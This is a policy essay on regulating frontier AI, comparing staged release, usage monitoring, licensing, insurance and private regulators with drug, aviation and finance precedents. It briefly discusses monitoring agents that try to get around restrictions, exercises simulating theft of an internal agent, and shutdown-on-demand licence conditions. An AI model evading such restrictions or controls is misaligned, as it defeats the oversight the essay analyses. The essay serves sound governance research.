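Hosted AI models meet some of these conditions unusually well. A developer can limit who uses a model, which tools it can operate and how many tasks it can run, and can change these limits within hours. Customers can often return to an earlier model, so withdrawing a new one may harm them less than withdrawing a medicine with no substitute harms patients.

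However, the first stage is unlikely to reveal a rare harm. If 10,000 people use a model for a month without a serious incident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three incidents per 10,000 users. Among 100 million users, that would allow up to 30,000 incidents a month. The early users may also be vetted partners, whose behaviour is a poor guide to what criminals would do. Staged release is therefore probably better at finding faults in a model's behaviour than at predicting misuse.

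Regulators could make permission for risky AI features temporary. For example, an agent's access to outside systems would expire after three months unless the developer submitted logs and incident rates that met criteria set at the start. A major update would restart the three-month period.

For open models, the follow-up has to come before the weights are published. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers and release the weights only after a fixed period without specified problems. This would delay some benefits of open models, but the developer could still withdraw the model while evidence accumulated.

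### Outside access to records of use

Researchers could use independent records to study Vioxx without relying on Merck, and seven reports of clots became strong evidence when compared with the number of vaccinations. In both cases, researchers could estimate how many people would have fallen ill without the drug or vaccine.

AI developers hold far richer records than drug companies do, because many customers use AI products on the developer's own servers. Ziosi and colleagues describe three kinds of useful data: how other products build on a model, what people do with those products, and what incidents follow. But the seller holds much of this data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists further obstacles, including privacy, the lack of systems for sharing what companies learn, and the difficulty of inferring actual effects from usage data.

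Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models and found that 15 use technology already in commercial production. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed on five. None of the 20 was adequate against a government running a model on its own equipment, so monitoring is more useful for overseeing ordinary customers than the most capable adversaries.

Cloud companies could be an alternative source of data. Ansari reports that Google's cloud platform keeps prompts and responses for certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, for 60 days regardless of Anthropic's policy. A regulator could compare Google's records with the developer's, though Google isn't a neutral observer because it sells access to these models and makes competing ones.

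The FDA's Sentinel system protects privacy by collecting only totals from insurers. An AI regulator could similarly ask each developer how many accounts per million it had closed for attempted hacking, or how often agents had tried to get around a restriction. An auditor would have to check the answers because, unlike an insurer, the developer is reporting on its own product.

Totals can also hide harm to one group. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives the example of longer chatbot sessions, which might be healthy for adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents. It also proposes escalating cases by severity, because one grave incident may matter more than thousands of trivial ones. Usage data would not provide a background rate for catastrophes, however much was collected.

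### A regulator that can judge the plan

Food inspectors could tell whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was any good, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. These failures are good evidence that a regulator needs expertise, but expertise is not always enough. The FDA approved aducanumab even though its own specialists saw the weakness in the case for the drug.

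The National Academies committee advises regulators to choose rules that suit their own capacity as well as the hazard. By that standard, rules that require regulators to read companies' plans suit AI better than they suited food, because there are far fewer plans. The Department of Agriculture had to oversee more than 4,700 meat and poultry plants, whereas a team of 50 specialists could provide five people for each of ten AI developers year-round.

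Hiring those 50 people would be difficult. Virtually all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). A regulator would have to offer competitive pay and manage the conflicts of interest of staff who came from AI developers or hope to work for them.

Reviewers would also need criteria for judging a plan. They could check whether it covers every recorded failure, whether each warning sign leads to a definite action, and who can stop a release, though without a validated endpoint they couldn't say that the plan reduces the risk to an acceptable level. A regulator that could reject a plan on these grounds, and had to publish its reasons, would do more than California's law now allows.

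### The management-based case

Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based rules for AI. They compare these rules to a leash, which allows movement but needs someone to hold it, and fixed rules to guardrails, which suit a known road. Companies would continually document what a system is for, look for ways it could fail, test it and revise their precautions. Regulators could demand more monitoring, or approve a company's plan themselves, if a system was riskier or had caused trouble before. Fixed rules could still cover well-understood dangers, such as how a chatbot responds to a request for help with self-harm.

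Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, while the human supervisor was allegedly watching television on a phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, though the need for such testing is easier to see after the crash.

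The argument for flexible rules is persuasive for frontier AI because the technology is so varied. But the evidence that such rules reduce harm comes from toxic pollution and foodborne illness, which can be counted. The record on major chemical accidents, a closer match for an AI catastrophe, is inconclusive. Proponents accept that companies left to police themselves may write plans only for show, so they call for audits and continuing oversight.

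### Buffers and exercises from finance

Mehta would also count the hours that experts spend attacking a model, weighted by their independence and access. With provisional weights of 0.2 for ordinary outside access and 1 for full access, 1,000 hours by an independent team using the public version would count as 200, while 300 hours by an equally independent team with full access would count as 300. Models with low totals would need stronger precautions. A third score would measure how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

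The weighting rightly gives more credit for deeper access, but hours of testing measure effort, as does the number of completed checks in aircraft software. Mehta acknowledges that the analogy is limited because AI capability can't be audited like a balance sheet, no market continuously reprices a developer's risk, and no central bank can rescue the world from a model that has spread. Ratios might therefore create false confidence.

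The proposed exercises seem more useful than the ratios. In one, a pretend insider would try to steal a company's internal agent, and observers would time how quickly the company and the government noticed and responded. Like a stress test, this requires no estimate of how likely the theft is. Officials could also practise for a problem that affects several developers at once, such as a trick that defeats the safeguards of two companies' models, since individual companies are badly placed to see that pattern.

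### Insurance and private regulators

Insurance would put the money of someone other than the developer at risk. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that a few frontier developers each carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer the developers own jointly, because each member would pay for the others' accidents and so have reason to watch them. If the developers refused, the government could force insurers to form a joint pool.

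Nuclear power is the encouraging precedent because its specialist American insurer employs engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. But insurers have sometimes reduced claims by helping clients hide evidence instead of preventing harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the government intervened. Trout concludes that insurers can price risks they recognise even when they can't measure them well, but fail badly on risks nobody has thought of.

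Price is a serious obstacle to insuring frontier AI developers. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Above about $500 million, the ordinary market probably wouldn't offer cover. A premium based mainly on a developer's size might discourage reckless expansion, but it wouldn't reward careful engineering. Even $2 billion would cover only a tiny part of the damage from a pandemic. An insurer could be a useful additional inspector, but its premium would be another unvalidated estimate of risk.

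Ball would have the government license several private regulators, which would set standards and audit developers once a year. Developers would join voluntarily, and those certified would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Competition among the private regulators would encourage them to try new methods. They would oversee the whole company, so models below a compute threshold would still be covered.

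Letting developers choose their regulator risks the leniency seen in Gujarat. Under Ball's safeguard, all clients of a private regulator that lost its licence for negligence would lose their legal protection, even those that had done nothing wrong. That gives each developer a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But if most of the industry used the same one, a government might hesitate to revoke its licence, as it might hesitate to close a very large bank. Assigning developers to regulators would reduce this danger, but it would also reduce the competition that Ball values.

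### Waiting for better evidence

Some people would rather not write special rules yet. Ball says that letting courts respond to harms as they appear is often better than passing laws against hypothetical ones. Ball makes an exception for frontier development and proposes private regulators for it instead. Early rules can become outdated. The model behind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's stress test went without an update for years, and AI's compute thresholds already miss important models. Rules also delay benefits, as they do for patients waiting for a medicine.

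Waiting doesn't always produce evidence. Vioxx was on sale for five years, and in that time nobody completed a placebo-controlled trial designed to measure its heart risk. For frequent harms, the case for waiting is a case for collecting data before regulating, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls incident reporting a critical first step towards weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. A few years without a catastrophe, however, would be very little evidence about the risk of one. More data also wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, which *Bounding the Black Box* treats as a question for public deliberation rather than for engineers.

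### A halt or a licence

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Coglianese and Crum note that some advocates want a moratorium on AI research or use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a related proposal for "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation that would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is strong if a mistake could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it.

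Taken literally, this standard would in effect halt frontier AI. Showing from experience alone that a model has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year would take 30,000 years of combined use without one. Aviation regulators have the same problem and certify software anyway, but they rely on slow changes to familiar designs and on decades of accident investigation, neither of which frontier AI has.

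Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely could reasonably accept a halt. But much would be lost if that person were wrong, and a halt in one country would not stop developers elsewhere or remove open models already in circulation. Ball sees no current way to establish a global system of control.

A licence could instead depend on safeguards an inspector can check. To get permission to train or release a more capable model, a developer would have to show that it could protect its weights, account for what its agents had done and shut down a model on demand. Passing would not prove that the new model was safe, but failing would be a good reason to stop. The conditions would have to be specific, unlike "substantial risk", which the 2026 policy on pathogen research does not define.
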